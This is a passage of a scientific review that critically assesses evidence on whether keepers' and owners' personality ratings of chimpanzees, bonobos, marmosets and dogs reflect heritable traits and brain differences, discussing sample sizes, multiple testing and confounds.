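Weiss, King and Figueredo (2000), in *The heritability of personality factors in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, addressed the problem of shared homes. For every pair of chimpanzees, they squared the difference between the two animals' scores on a trait. They then used regression to test whether the squared difference depended on how closely the two were related and on whether they lived in the same zoo. If the scores have a variance of 1, the expected squared difference is 2 for two unrelated animals in different zoos. For related animals, it is lower by 2R × h², where R is their relatedness and h² is the trait's heritability. At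 a heritability of 0.63, full siblings (R = 0.5) in different zoos would have an expected squared difference of 1.37.

Only Dominance was significantly heritable among the six traits, and sharing a zoo had a negligible effect on all of them. This is good evidence that keepers who rated generously or harshly did not produce the result for Dominance, since their influence should have made unrelated animals in the same zoo receive similar ratings too. King and Figueredo (1997), in *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality*, had also found that the traits were related in the same way across zoos.

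Homes could still influence personality even if the zoo effect is negligible. If keepers compare each chimpanzee with the others they look after, the average score will be about the same at every zoo, even if one zoo's animals really are bolder than another's. The zoo effect also doesn't capture what relatives share within a zoo, such as a mother, or any similarity in their scores that arises because keepers know or see that the animals are related.

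Wilson, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Chimpanzee Personality and the Arginine Vasopressin Receptor 1A Genotype*, fitted an animal model to ratings of 129 chimpanzees, 110 in Japanese facilities and 19 in a sanctuary in Guinea. Their heritability estimates seem quite different from those of a 2000 study, which they report found a heritability of 0.63 for Dominance and no evidence that the other five traits were heritable.

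| Trait | Result in 2000 | Estimate in 2016 | 95 per cent interval in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.44 |
| Extraversion | no evidence | 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.76 |
| Conscientiousness | no evidence | 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.41 |
| Agreeableness | no evidence | 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.56 |
| Neuroticism | no evidence | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.28 |
| Openness | no evidence | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.52 |

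Dominance went from being the only heritable trait to ranking in the middle of the list. Wilson and colleagues suggest that their statistical method works better with small samples. They may be right, but their sample contained little information about kinship. They knew both parents of only 68 chimpanzees, and none of the parents of the 19 in Guinea. A heritability of 0.24 also implies a correlation of 0.12 between full siblings and 0.06 between half-siblings, and measuring correlations this small takes many pairs of relatives.

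The paper notes that none of the intervals includes zero, but none could have, whatever the data were, because the method assumes that the genetic variance is positive. The lower bounds are more informative, and five of the six are 0.03 or 0.04.

The 2016 model also had no term for the institution where each chimpanzee lived. Seventy-seven of the chimpanzees lived in one sanctuary with one set of raters, while another 33 lived in ten institutions that each had their own raters. The genetic estimate could therefore include any resemblance between relatives that came from sharing an institution. The 2000 study gives some reason to think this effect was small, but its evidence comes from different chimpanzees with different raters.

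### What happens when the model includes homes and mothers

A study of bonobos shows how much a home effect can matter. In *Bonobo personality traits are heritable and associated with vasopressin receptor gene 1a variation*, Staes, Weiss and colleagues (2016) estimated heritability for six rated traits in more than 100 zoo bonobos. They also observed 46 bonobos in six European zoos and combined the frequencies and durations of the animals' behaviours into four more traits.

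In a simple model, the heritabilities of the rated traits ranged from 0.17 to 0.31. They fell to between 0.08 and 0.19 when the team accounted for group, mother, age and sex. The estimates for observed behaviour, where the team also accounted for rank, changed even more. The heritability of observed Sociability dropped from 0.58 to 0.13, and its variance among groups was nearly three times its genetic variance. Much of what had looked like inheritance was apparently the effect of living in a particular group.

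The larger model may overcorrect. A mother's offspring share her genes as well as her care, so a term for the mother can absorb some of their genetic resemblance. A term for the group can do the same where groups contain families. The true figures could therefore lie between the two sets of estimates, but a heritability from a model without these terms is still best treated as an upper estimate.

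The bonobo study helps answer the charge of projection. Different observers' counts agreed closely (average correlation 0.86), and a count of grooming bouts leaves much less room for a keeper's beliefs than a score for "friendly". The final heritability estimates for counted behaviour (0.06 to 0.13) were only slightly lower than those for ratings. If only the ratings had been heritable, there would have been reason to suspect the raters. However, the two methods did not always measure the same thing. Rated and observed Openness correlated at 0.52, but most other correlations between ratings and behaviour were weak.

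### Chimpanzees that grew up without their mothers

A 2015 study grouped 238 captive chimpanzees from two colonies by how they were reared. Traits related to emotion were significantly heritable among chimpanzees reared by their mothers, while personality was largely independent of relatedness among those reared in a nursery.

The nursery-reared chimpanzees at the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta were infants that staff had removed from their mothers within 30 days of birth because of poor maternal care, injury or illness (Latzman, Hopkins and colleagues, 2014, *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*). Staff put these infants in incubators, fed them human infant formula and then kept them with others of the same age until they were three, when they joined larger groups. Mother-reared chimpanzees stayed with their mothers for at least two and a half years, in groups of 4 to 20.

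The difference between the two kinds of upbringing suggests that keepers did not give relatives similar scores just because they looked alike. Nursery-reared siblings look alike too, so that bias should have made the ratings of nursery-reared chimpanzees heritable as well. It is harder to rule out that keepers were influenced by knowing which animals were related, since they may not think of two animals from the nursery as a family.

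But the result makes the mother's influence a more serious alternative to genes as an explanation. Young chimpanzees might learn from an anxious mother to be anxious, in which case removing her would remove the resemblance. Alternatively, the nursery may have disturbed development so much that genetic differences no longer showed. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving infants to unrelated foster mothers and checking whether the infants came to resemble the foster mother or the biological one. The nursery comparison cannot separate them because it removed maternal care altogether and infants did not enter the nursery at random. The nursery-reared group may also have had too few close relatives to reveal a modest heritability, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ.

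### Dogs and their owners

All the ape studies are small, and in most of them the same few people rated many related animals. *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems. It combines a survey of the owners of 18,385 purebred and mixed-breed pet dogs with DNA from 2,155 dogs. Most of the behavioural traits had heritabilities above 25 per cent.

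Researchers can use DNA to estimate how genetically similar two animals are, even if nobody has recorded their parents. Most of the owners in the dog survey presumably did not know one another, and few would have known that their dog was distantly related to another dog in it. Shared keepers and family reputations are therefore much less plausible explanations for similar ratings of relatives than they are in a zoo.

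Breed stereotypes could still make the owners' ratings look heritable. Someone who has heard that retrievers are friendly may describe a retriever as friendly, and retrievers are genetically similar to one another. But Morrill and colleagues found that breed explained just 9 per cent of the behavioural variation between individual dogs. Even if stereotypes produced all of that 9 per cent, it would be well below the heritability of most traits. The mixed-breed dogs provide a further check, because their behaviour also varied with their breed ancestry, which owners may not know. Hekman notes in her summary, *Breed, Behavior, and Mutt Genomics*, that the project studied how difficult it is to judge a mixed-breed dog's ancestry by eye.

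The survey is therefore stronger evidence than the ape studies that people's reports about animals reflect something the animals inherit. It does not show that owners' reports of fearfulness, for example, reflect fearfulness, because an owner may react to a dog's size or face as a keeper might to a chimpanzee's. Each dog also usually lives with the person who describes it, so an anxious owner could influence both the dog and the answers.

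### A heritability that is too high

The marmosets whose hair cortisol had the unexpected relation to Sociability also illustrate how heritability depends on reliability. Inoue-Murayama and colleagues fitted animal models to the ratings of the males, who made up 68 of the 77 animals. The median heritability across their models was 0.40 for Dominance, 0.62 for Sociability and 0.62 for Neuroticism.

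An averaged rating with a reliability of 0.70 owes 30 per cent of its variation to disagreement between raters and other random error. Such error shouldn't follow relatedness, so the heritability of the rating should not exceed 0.70. Dividing heritability by reliability gives the genetic share of the variation on which the raters agree:

- Dominance: 0.40 / 0.64 = 0.63
- Sociability: 0.62 / 0.70 = 0.89
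- Neuroticism: 0.62 / 0.50 = 1.24

Taken literally, the calculation attributes almost 90 per cent of the reliable variation in Sociability to genetic differences, leaving hardly anything for upbringing, cage-mates or age. This is very hard to believe, especially as just under a third of the marmosets had been reared by hand or lived alone. For Neuroticism the same calculation gives 124 per cent, which is impossible.

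Chance is the simplest explanation. With 77 animals and two or three raters each, the 95 per cent interval for a reliability of 0.70 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.80. Even if the heritability of Sociability were exactly 0.62, the genetic share could therefore be anywhere from 78 to 100 per cent. The heritability estimate is surely inexact too. In the chimpanzee study, which had nearly twice as many animals, the interval around the highest heritability estimate ran from 0.10 to 0.76. An error of 0.30 in the marmoset estimate would be unremarkable, and a heritability of 0.32 would lower the genetic share of Sociability to 46 per cent. The reliability of Neuroticism is similarly uncertain, at roughly 0.25 to 0.67, so a heritability of 0.62 is just possible.

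Shared surroundings may also have raised the marmoset estimates. The models adjusted for whether a marmoset was reared by its parents and whether it lived with others, but these measures are much cruder than the separate terms for group and mother that halved some of the bonobo estimates.

The limit on heritability holds only if the raters' individual errors are unrelated to kinship. Suppose one of the three keepers thinks of a certain family as nervous and the other two do not. The disagreement lowers the reliability of the ratings, but that keeper's scores still make the family members' ratings more alike. A heritability above the reliability would then be a sign of the bias that heritability is supposed to exclude. Nothing in the data shows that this happened, but 61 of the 77 animals were born on site, so the keepers could easily have learned which animals were related.

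Hair cortisol had a heritability of 0.36 in the same analysis, so relatives in this colony resembled one another in at least one trait that did not depend on keepers' opinions. Testing whether the same genes influence both cortisol and Sociability would require a model of the two together.

### Looking for particular genes

A specific gene would be a more informative check than overall relatedness, because biologists may know what the gene does. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene in advance for its known biology and compare animals with different versions of it. Several teams have tried this with rated personality, and their results are much less consistent than the heritability estimates.

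The favourite candidate is AVPR1a, the gene for a receptor that responds to vasopressin, a signalling molecule involved in stress and social behaviour. Interest in it came partly from research on voles. Prairie voles form strong preferences for a partner, unlike montane voles, and have a longer stretch of repeated DNA near the gene. But Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern did not hold across 21 vole species.

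Many chimpanzees lack a stretch of about 350 DNA letters near the same gene. In an early study of 83 chimpanzees, the gene was not related to personality overall, but among carriers of the version with this stretch, males had higher Dominance and lower Conscientiousness than females. Latzman and colleagues then found similar sex differences in 116 chimpanzees, but 79 of these animals had been in the earlier study, so this was not an independent replication.

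Wilson and colleagues found no such difference between the sexes. Chimpanzees with the long version were more conscientious, but the interval included zero once the team adjusted for sex. Chimpanzees with two short versions were more extraverted, though only in the model with the most terms. If the long version promotes sociable behaviour, they would be expected to be less extraverted.

In bonobos, Staes and colleagues tested ten traits for an association with the gene and found two, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.049. Neither would be significant after correction for ten tests. One was with Openness measured from observed behaviour. The gene was not significantly related to rated Openness, even though the two measures were correlated and many more bonobos had ratings.

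The marmoset study also found an association with AVPR1a. Males with at least one short version had Neuroticism scores 9 to 10 points lower than males with two long ones, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The researchers had expected the opposite, that the long version would be the favourable one. The size of the difference is also suspicious, because it would mean that one variant accounts for over a tenth of the variation in Neuroticism, and the comparison depends on just 12 males with two long versions.

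The same study looked at OPRM1, the gene for a receptor that responds to the body's own opioids. Marmosets with two copies of one variant had lower Dominance, lower Neuroticism and more hair cortisol. In rhesus macaques, a variant with a similar function had been associated with more aggression and less cortisol, so two of the three marmoset results were the opposite of what the macaque findings would predict. The team tested four variants against three traits and cortisol, with three models for each combination, or 48 models in all. Inoue-Murayama and colleagues warn that the associations may be false positives.

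Results for serotonin, another signalling molecule, are also mixed. In an earlier study, chimpanzees with two copies of a variant of the serotonin 1a receptor gene groomed less and were rated more anxious. *Personality, subjective well-being, and the serotonin 1a receptor gene in common marmosets* (Weiss, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2021) reports no significant association between variants of this gene and any trait in 128 marmosets, including the original 77. These variants were different from the one studied in chimpanzees, so the result neither contradicts nor supports the earlier finding.

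*Polymorphism of the Tryptophan Hydroxylase 2 (TPH2) Gene Is Associated with Chimpanzee Neuroticism* reports somewhat better evidence for a gene involved in making serotonin. The gene's relation with Neuroticism had the same direction and a similar size in chimpanzees at a Japanese sanctuary and in Guinea, and it was significant in the combined sample after correction for six tests. A relation with Dominance found in the Japanese sanctuary was not significant in Guinea.

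Human research gives good reason for caution about all of these findings. Duke University's *Is This the Golden Age of Behavioral Genetics* (2021) describes a consensus among behaviour geneticists that the significant findings of human candidate-gene studies were false positives. It criticises those studies for testing many interactions without adjusting for the number of tests. The differences between male and female chimpanzees were interactions of this kind.

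Wilson and colleagues defend studying candidate genes because searching the whole genome would take far more great apes than anyone could ever study. They argue that a hypothesis based on a gene's known function can make up for a small sample. But researchers had plausible hypotheses about the human genes too. If ape personality is like human personality, each variant has a tiny effect, and a hundred apes are far too few to detect it. Even the dog survey, with DNA from more than 2,000 animals, found only 11 places in the genome significantly related to behaviour.

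A rated trait can be substantially heritable even if candidate genes have failed, because thousands of variants could add up to that heritability while each has an effect too small to find in a study of 100 animals. But without a successful candidate gene, nobody can yet trace a path from a known gene through an animal's biology to a keeper's rating.

### If everything is heritable

A finding that rated boldness has a heritability of 0.30 might tell us little about boldness, even if it came from a large study that used separate homes and independent raters and solved every other practical problem.

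*A phenotypic null hypothesis for the genetics of personality* (Turkheimer, Pettersson and Horn, 2014) gives the most developed version of this objection. It starts from what Turkheimer calls the first law of behaviour genetics, that all psychological traits are heritable. Even divorce is heritable, yet nobody concludes that there is a biological mechanism for divorce. People differ genetically in countless ways that affect how they live, and some of these differences make divorce more or less likely.

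Turkheimer distinguishes weak from strong genetic explanation. A weak explanation is only a correlation between genetic differences and differences in the trait. A strong explanation identifies a specific mechanism, as with Huntington's disease, where a mutation in a single gene causes both uncontrolled movements and dementia. Heritability provides only a weak explanation, and he thinks decades of attempts to move from heritability to strong explanations of personality have mostly failed.

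Statistical evidence also supports the objection. When researchers analyse the genetic and environmental parts of human personality separately, they find the same five factors in both. In one study, the genetic components correlated above 0.95 with those in the ordinary scores. If the Big Five corresponded to five biological systems, one might expect genetic influences to fall into those five groups and the effects of experience to follow some other pattern. The phenotypic null hypothesis is the assumption that the observed match is normal, and that genetic analysis will show that traits are heritable and share some genetic background but will otherwise mostly reproduce the pattern already visible in people's behaviour.

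Heritability therefore cannot show that an animal's rating measures the trait it is named after. If a researcher added a monkey's boldness score to its tail length and called the total "charisma", charisma would be heritable. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, a successful prediction that a trait will be heritable does little to favour one interpretation of a rating over another, because that prediction is nearly always correct. Comparing heritability estimates does not help either. Turkheimer reports that differences between the heritabilities of human personality traits do not replicate, and the chimpanzee estimates for Dominance, 0.63 and then 0.24, suggest the same is true of apes.

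The best reply is that the law applies to real differences, and critics of animal ratings have doubted whether the ratings reflect any. Random numbers and a keeper's passing impressions are not heritable, so a rating that is heritable when relatives live apart and have different raters must depend on something in the animals. Turkheimer would probably agree, since he insists that genetic influence is real and objects only to treating it as a mechanism. Heritability therefore helps answer the suspicion that people invent animals' personalities, but it does little to show what the raters are responding to.

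A stricter test would combine heritability with behaviour. Researchers could check whether keepers' ratings of one bonobo's Openness predict how much its half-sibling in another zoo explores, as recorded by observers who know neither the ratings nor the pedigree. Shared keepers and family reputations could not explain this correlation. Keepers' reactions to an animal's looks could explain it only if looks and behaviour were genetically linked.

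Staes and colleagues' final heritability estimates were 0.09 for rated Openness and 0.06 for observed Openness. Even if exactly the same genes influenced both, the expected correlation between one half-sibling's rated Openness and the other's observed Openness would be only 0.25 × √(0.09 × 0.06), or about 0.02. A study would need over 20,000 pairs to have a good chance of detecting it. If both heritabilities were 0.30, about 1,400 pairs would be enough. No zoo population of apes comes close to either number, but a survey of dogs might.

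## What do brain scans and brain chemistry add?

Lasting differences in behaviour presumably depend on differences in the brain, just as nearly all of them are heritable. An accurate personality rating should therefore correlate with something in the brain, so finding a correlation does not show that the rating measures the trait it is named after. Brain measures are more informative when researchers can predict which region or molecule should matter. Unlike with a pedigree, researchers can also sometimes alter that region or molecule and see whether the animal's behaviour changes. Studies of rated animals mostly report only correlations, in samples that are probably too small. In the more convincing experiments, researchers measured monkeys' anxiety with a test rather than ratings.

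### How researchers measure grey matter

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can distinguish grey matter, which contains most of the brain's nerve-cell bodies, from white matter, which is mostly the fibres connecting them. Chimpanzees won't lie still in a scanner, so staff scan them under anaesthetic, often during an annual health check. These scans show the size and shape of the brain but not how it responds when a rival comes near.

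If researchers already have a region in mind, they can trace its outline on successive slices of the scan, add up the areas and divide by the size of the hemisphere, so that animals with large brains do not get high values for every region. Otherwise they can use voxel-based morphometry, which compares the animals at every small location (voxel) in the brain. Software removes the skull from each image and identifies the grey matter. It then builds an average brain, called a template, and warps each animal's grey matter to fit it, so that each voxel marks roughly the same place in every animal. Warping stretches some areas and shrinks others, so the software rescales the values to preserve the original amount of grey matter, for instance doubling them where an area shrank to half its size. Finally, it blurs each image slightly, because brains fold differently and the match is never exact.

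Each animal now has a grey matter value at every voxel, and the software fits the same regression at all of them:

grey matter = constant + b × rating + effects of sex, scanner and so on + residual.

Voxels where b differs significantly from zero appear in colour on a map of the brain. A "region" on such a map is a group of neighbouring coloured voxels.

### Scans of rated chimpanzees

Blatchley and Hopkins (2010), in *Subgenual cingulate cortex and personality in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, compared personality ratings of 74 chimpanzees with the percentage of grey matter in the subgenual cingulate cortex, a small area near the front of each hemisphere's inner surface. According to Weiss and colleagues, chimpanzees rated higher on Dominance and Conscientiousness had more grey matter there. Rank does not obviously explain this, because high-ranking males at Gombe were high in Dominance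 but low in Conscientiousness. If high rank increased grey matter in this area, we would expect chimpanzees with more of it to be lower in Conscientiousness. One later summary describes the link as a finding about males, which would mean it came from fewer than 74 animals.

In 2015, Latzman, Hecht and colleagues examined more of the frontal cortex in 107 chimpanzees. Those with higher Openness and Extraversion had more grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides. Those with higher Dominance had more in the left anterior cingulate and the right prefrontal cortex. An article in The Psychologist raised the question of whether such differences are a cause or a consequence of personality. A chimpanzee that plays with others all day has very different experiences from one that sits alone, and experience can change the brain.

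Another study, of 191 chimpanzees in Atlanta and Texas, focused on the amygdala and the hippocampus, which earlier research had linked to emotion. Amygdala volume was not significantly related to any trait, although the researchers had expected it to be related to positive and negative emotion. Hippocampal volume was related to impulsivity, with a standardised effect of 0.15, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation.

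Even this result is weak. The researchers had divided the same ratings into two, three, four and five traits, so with two brain structures they had 28 relations to test. Three were significant at the 5 per cent level, when about 1.4 would be expected by chance. The three traits were also much the same tendency towards uncontrolled behaviour, described at different levels of detail. The researchers had predicted a relation with the hippocampus, but not its direction. More impulsive animals had a larger hippocampus, and the researchers interpreted this as support for its role in behavioural control, although they describe it as helping to inhibit behaviour, which might lead one to expect a smaller one.

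### Five regions at an uncorrected threshold

Hopkins, Mulholland and Latzman (2023), in *Characterizing the personality and gray matter volume of chimpanzees*, looked for brain regions related to both Extraversion and joint attention (here, following someone else's gaze or pointing). Difficulty with joint attention is characteristic of autism, and they wanted to know whether chimpanzees could serve as a model of autism. Their 189 chimpanzees came from the same two colonies as those in the hippocampus study, so the samples must have shared many animals.

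In one task, an experimenter stood between two plastic stations, pointed at one and called the chimpanzee's name. The chimpanzee scored a point if it looked at, turned towards or touched the correct station. In a second task, the experimenter looked over the chimpanzee's shoulder as if something were behind it, then added pointing and finally calling if it did not turn round. After adjustment for rearing, sex and age, rated Extraversion correlated at 0.37 with the pointing task and 0.19 with the looking task. These correlations are better evidence for the ratings than any of the scan results, because they connect keepers' impressions to scored behaviour. However, a chimpanzee that is merely interested in people might both seem extraverted to its keepers and follow an experimenter's pointing.

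For the 155 chimpanzees with scans, Hopkins and colleagues made one map of voxels related to joint attention and another of voxels related to Extraversion. They used an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.01 and kept the places where the maps overlapped. This left five main regions in the temporal and frontal lobes, including the inferior frontal gyrus, part of which corresponds to an area involved in human speech.

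"Uncorrected" means that the threshold applies to each voxel separately, however many there are. If a brain had 100,000 voxels and none of them had anything to do with Extraversion, about 1,000 would still pass. Blurring also makes neighbouring voxels alike, so false positives come in patches that look like genuine regions. (Uncorrected testing of this kind once produced apparent activity in the brain of a dead salmon.)

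Requiring voxels to pass on both maps is much stricter. If the maps were independent, 0.01 × 0.01 of the voxels would pass both by chance, or 10 in 100,000. But the maps come from the same brains and the scores behind them are correlated, so a voxel that passes by chance on one map is more likely to pass on the other. With a correlation of 0.30 between the scores, the expected number rises to about 40. The overlap is still better evidence than either map alone, but we can't tell from the threshold how often five regions would overlap by chance. Researchers could estimate this by randomly shuffling the pairs of scores among the chimpanzees' brains, remaking both maps and counting the overlapping regions. If they did this a thousand times and rarely found five, chance would be a poor explanation.

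Age is another possible explanation. Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the maps for sex, scanner and rearing, but not for age or overall brain size. Older animals had lower Extraversion in the hippocampus study. If grey matter also shrinks with age, Extraversion would correlate with grey matter in many places, even if neither affected the other. Adjusting for rearing partly corrects for age because the wild-born chimpanzees were mostly the oldest.

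Hopkins and colleagues also report no comparison with the other four rated traits. If a map for Agreeableness had shown the same five regions, we would learn little from them about Extraversion in particular. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that objectively measured traits might be more useful than ratings for studying the biology of personality.

### How many brains are enough?

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, argue that human studies need far larger samples than most researchers have used, because the correlations are small. In very large human samples, neuroticism correlates with amygdala volume at only about 0.10. *From big associations to big practices* (2025) cites a study of 1,107 people that found no significant relation between any Big Five trait and several measures of brain structure.

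The table gives the true correlation that a study of each size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting in a single test at the 5 per cent level. A study that searched the whole brain and properly corrected for multiple tests would need a larger sample to detect the same correlation.

| Number of subjects | Correlation the study can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 107 | 0.27 |
| 155 | 0.22 |
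| 191 | 0.20 |
| 780 | 0.10 |
| 3,100 | 0.05 |

Studies with small samples miss real correlations. They also exaggerate the ones they find, which may have happened with the marmosets' hair cortisol. With 155 chimpanzees, a correlation must reach about 0.21 to pass a two-sided test at p < 0.01. A true correlation of 0.10 will pass only about 9 per cent of the time, and when it does, it will appear at least twice as strong as it is. If 5,000 of 100,000 voxels really correlate with Extraversion at 0.10, about 450 of them will pass, along with about 950 of the 95,000 unrelated voxels. About two thirds of the voxels coloured on the map will then be false positives.

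The direction of a correlation can also be unreliable. *Neurofunctional underpinnings of individual differences in visual episodic memory performance* (2023) reports correlations between brain activity and memory in samples of 26 to 1,000 people, drawn repeatedly from a larger group. The correlations varied widely in small samples, sometimes changing sign, and became stable only above 500 people.

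A large sample still doesn't show why a relation exists. *Widespread associations between trait conscientiousness and thickness of brain cortical regions* reports no relation between any Big Five trait and grey matter volume in 578 older Scottish adults. More conscientious people had a thicker cortex in several areas, but this relation weakened after adjustment for smoking and biological signs of long-term stress. Some of the relation may therefore come from how conscientious people live.

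Some researchers dispute that brain research needs thousands of subjects. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, defend methods that combine signals from the whole brain into one prediction instead of testing each voxel separately. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, add that a better design can help, for example by including subjects who differ widely on the trait.

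These replies offer little support for the chimpanzee studies, which tested voxels or regions separately. Even for methods that combine voxels or regions, *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* (June 2026) estimates that about 500 people are needed, though fewer were enough in one carefully targeted group. Five hundred is more than twice the largest chimpanzee sample. Brain differences might be more closely related to personality in chimpanzees than in people, because chimpanzees in a colony live more uniform lives. But the effect of 0.15 for the hippocampus gives little reason to expect correlations of 0.40.

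### Serotonin in rated chimpanzees and tested marmosets

Drugs that increase the availability of serotonin are common treatments for anxiety and depression. Serotonin is difficult to measure in a living ape's brain, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence in the blood.

In *The Role of Serotonergic Gene Methylation in Regulating Anxiety-Related Personality Traits*, Staes, Guevara and colleagues (2022) used ratings by 17 staff members and blood samples from 49 chimpanzees. They measured methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, at 48 sites in two serotonin genes. One gene codes for a receptor and the other for a transporter that removes serotonin after it has carried a signal. Methylation near the start of a gene usually reduces its activity. Unlike the DNA sequence, methylation can change with experience.

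Nine of the 48 sites were significantly related to at least one rated trait after correction for multiple tests. Staes and colleagues had expected relations mainly with Dominance, Reactivity and Extraversion, the traits that include anxious and impulsive behaviour in chimpanzees. But of the 12 significant relations they describe, six were with Agreeableness, three with Openness, two with Dominance, one with Reactivity and none with Extraversion.

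The team also applied the corrections to each trait separately, so they did not account for testing five traits. When the team combined the sites in each gene into a few summary scores, none of the scores was significantly related to any trait. Sites within the same gene were related to traits in opposite directions, which may be biologically real but makes it easier to explain almost any result afterwards. Methylation also differs between tissues, so a blood sample may not reflect methylation in the brain. The blood samples and the ratings were more than two years apart on average.

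There is similar evidence for dopamine, another signalling molecule. Hopkins and colleagues report that, in 51 chimpanzees, methylation of a dopamine receptor gene correlated at 0.46 with performance on the looking task. An earlier study had linked methylation of the same gene to rated Extraversion. This result is more interesting because it connects one biological measure to both a rating and a scored task. But the measurements again come from blood, and 51 animals are too few for a precise estimate.

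Researchers have measured serotonin in the marmoset brain itself, but they assessed anxiety with a behavioural test rather than ratings. In the test, they confine a marmoset to one quarter of its cage, and an unfamiliar person in a latex mask then stands 30 centimetres away and looks it in the eye for two minutes. *Glutamate Within the Marmoset Anterior Hippocampus Interacts with Area 25* describes how highly anxious marmosets retreat to the back or top of the cage. Their calls and head movements can also count towards the score. *Age-related dysfunctions of the neuroendocrine axes in nonhuman primates* (Goncharova, 2026) summarises work in which highly anxious marmosets had less serotonin in the amygdala, a smaller dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, and a smaller prefrontal area closely connected to the amygdala.

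This finding would support keepers' ratings of Neuroticism only if the marmosets they rate as timid are also the ones that retreat from the masked stranger. They may not be. *A dimensional approach to modeling symptoms of neuropsychiatric disorders* reports only a weak correlation between marmosets' reactions to an unfamiliar person and their reactions to a snake, even though both tests are meant to measure anxious temperament.

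### Anxious temperament and its built-in cortisol

Kalin, Fox and colleagues have studied anxious temperament in young rhesus monkeys, a trait they compare to extreme shyness in children. To measure it, a researcher separates a monkey from its cage-mate and moves it to a test cage, where an unfamiliar person stands in profile without making eye contact. The monkey scores higher if it freezes longer, coos less and has more cortisol in its blood.

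Researchers give a monkey radioactive glucose before the test to find out which parts of the brain are involved. Active cells absorb more of it and keep it, so a scan taken afterwards shows where the brain used the most energy while the monkey faced the intruder. This is an advantage over the chimpanzee scans, which measure only structure.

*Trait-Like Brain Activity during Adolescence Predicts Anxious Temperament in Primates* used 36 monkeys selected from 116: the 12 with the most stable high levels of freezing, 12 with stable middle levels and 12 with stable low levels. Selecting monkeys this way makes a relation with brain activity easier to detect, but it also makes the correlation larger than it would be in an unselected group. If the selected monkeys' scores are 1.4 times as spread out as those of monkeys in general, a correlation of 0.30 in the population becomes about 0.40 in the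 sample.

Cortisol cannot validate the score because it is part of the score. If researchers standardised and averaged freezing, cooing and cortisol, and the three were completely unrelated, each would still correlate with the average at 1/√3, or 0.58, because it makes up a third of the average. That is higher than the correlation of 0.43 between Sociability and hair cortisol in marmosets, but it would not show that the score measures a trait.

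Brain measures can have the same problem. If activity in a region correlates at 0.50 with cortisol and has no relation to behaviour, it will still correlate at 0.29 with the combined score. This would be a real finding about how cortisol is controlled, but not about fearful behaviour. Researchers therefore need to show that activity in the region predicts freezing or cooing when each is analysed separately.

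*Rhesus infant nervous temperament predicts peri-adolescent central amygdala metabolism & behavioral inhibition* (2024) provides the best evidence from brain activity for a personality rating. Staff at a primate centre in California rated infant monkeys for nervous temperament. When the monkeys were approaching adolescence, researchers exposed them to an intruder and scored how much they froze, with help from a machine-learning program. Monkeys rated more nervous as infants froze more, and those that froze more had higher energy use in a brain area that includes the central nucleus of the amygdala.

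The staff could not have known these results when they rated the infants. Research in Wisconsin had found the same relation between freezing and the central amygdala in monkeys with very different upbringings, so the region was not singled out only because it had the strongest correlation among thousands of voxels. However, the Californian sample was entirely female, and early experience might have influenced both the infants' nervousness and their later brain activity.

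### What happens when researchers change the brain

A lesion experiment can rule out such alternative explanations. If researchers destroy part of the brain in randomly chosen animals and those animals become less fearful than the others, neither rank nor upbringing can explain the difference. Ventura-Silva, Melo and colleagues (2013) found that damaging the central nucleus of the amygdala in rats reduced the anxious behaviour that follows prolonged stress (*Excitotoxic lesions in the central nucleus of the amygdala*).

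Researchers can also temporarily switch off cells in a chosen brain region. They make the cells produce an artificial receptor, then give the animal a drug that inhibits cells with that receptor. *Chemogenetic Inhibition of the Amygdala Modulates Emotional Behavior Expression* reports that doing this to the amygdala of infant rhesus monkeys changed their emotional behaviour. Before adding the receptor, the researchers gave the infants the drug alone and found that their freezing, hostility and anxiety did not differ significantly from those of monkeys in an earlier study, so the drug alone was unlikely to explain the change.

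*Glutamate Within the Marmoset Anterior Hippocampus Interacts with Area 25* reports that highly anxious marmosets had less of the signalling molecule glutamate in the hippocampus, and that raising it there in a follow-up experiment reduced their anxiety. Without the experiment, the correlation could have meant that anxiety lowers glutamate.

Gene expression, the extent to which cells use a gene, raises the same question of cause and effect. *Novel Primate Model of Serotonin Transporter Genetic Polymorphisms Associated with Gene Expression* links natural variants of the serotonin transporter gene in marmosets to both the gene's expression and anxiety. Anxiety cannot have changed the variants an animal inherited, but it could have changed the gene's expression. Raising or lowering expression in one brain region and then testing the animals would show whether expression affects anxiety. It would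 also point to a particular molecule, whereas a lesion destroys whole cells, which contain thousands of different molecules.

Experiments can also show how misleading brain volume may be. *Over-activation of primate subgenual cingulate cortex* reports that seven marmosets were more anxious after a drug had over-activated this area than after a harmless salt solution. Yet chimpanzees with high Dominance, a trait that includes being less fearful and anxious, have more grey matter there. Both findings can be true, because more grey matter need not mean more activity, but a link between high Dominance and less grey matter could also have seemed reasonable. Similarly, some experiments have found that macaques are more excitable after damage to the hippocampus, while chimpanzees with a larger hippocampus were more impulsive.

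An experiment can show that a brain region affects anxiety without showing that the region explains why some animals are more anxious than others. A car won't run without its battery, but differences between batteries do not explain why some cars are faster. The marmoset glutamate research handles this problem better than a lesion study can, because it changed the same variable that differed naturally between anxious and calm animals.

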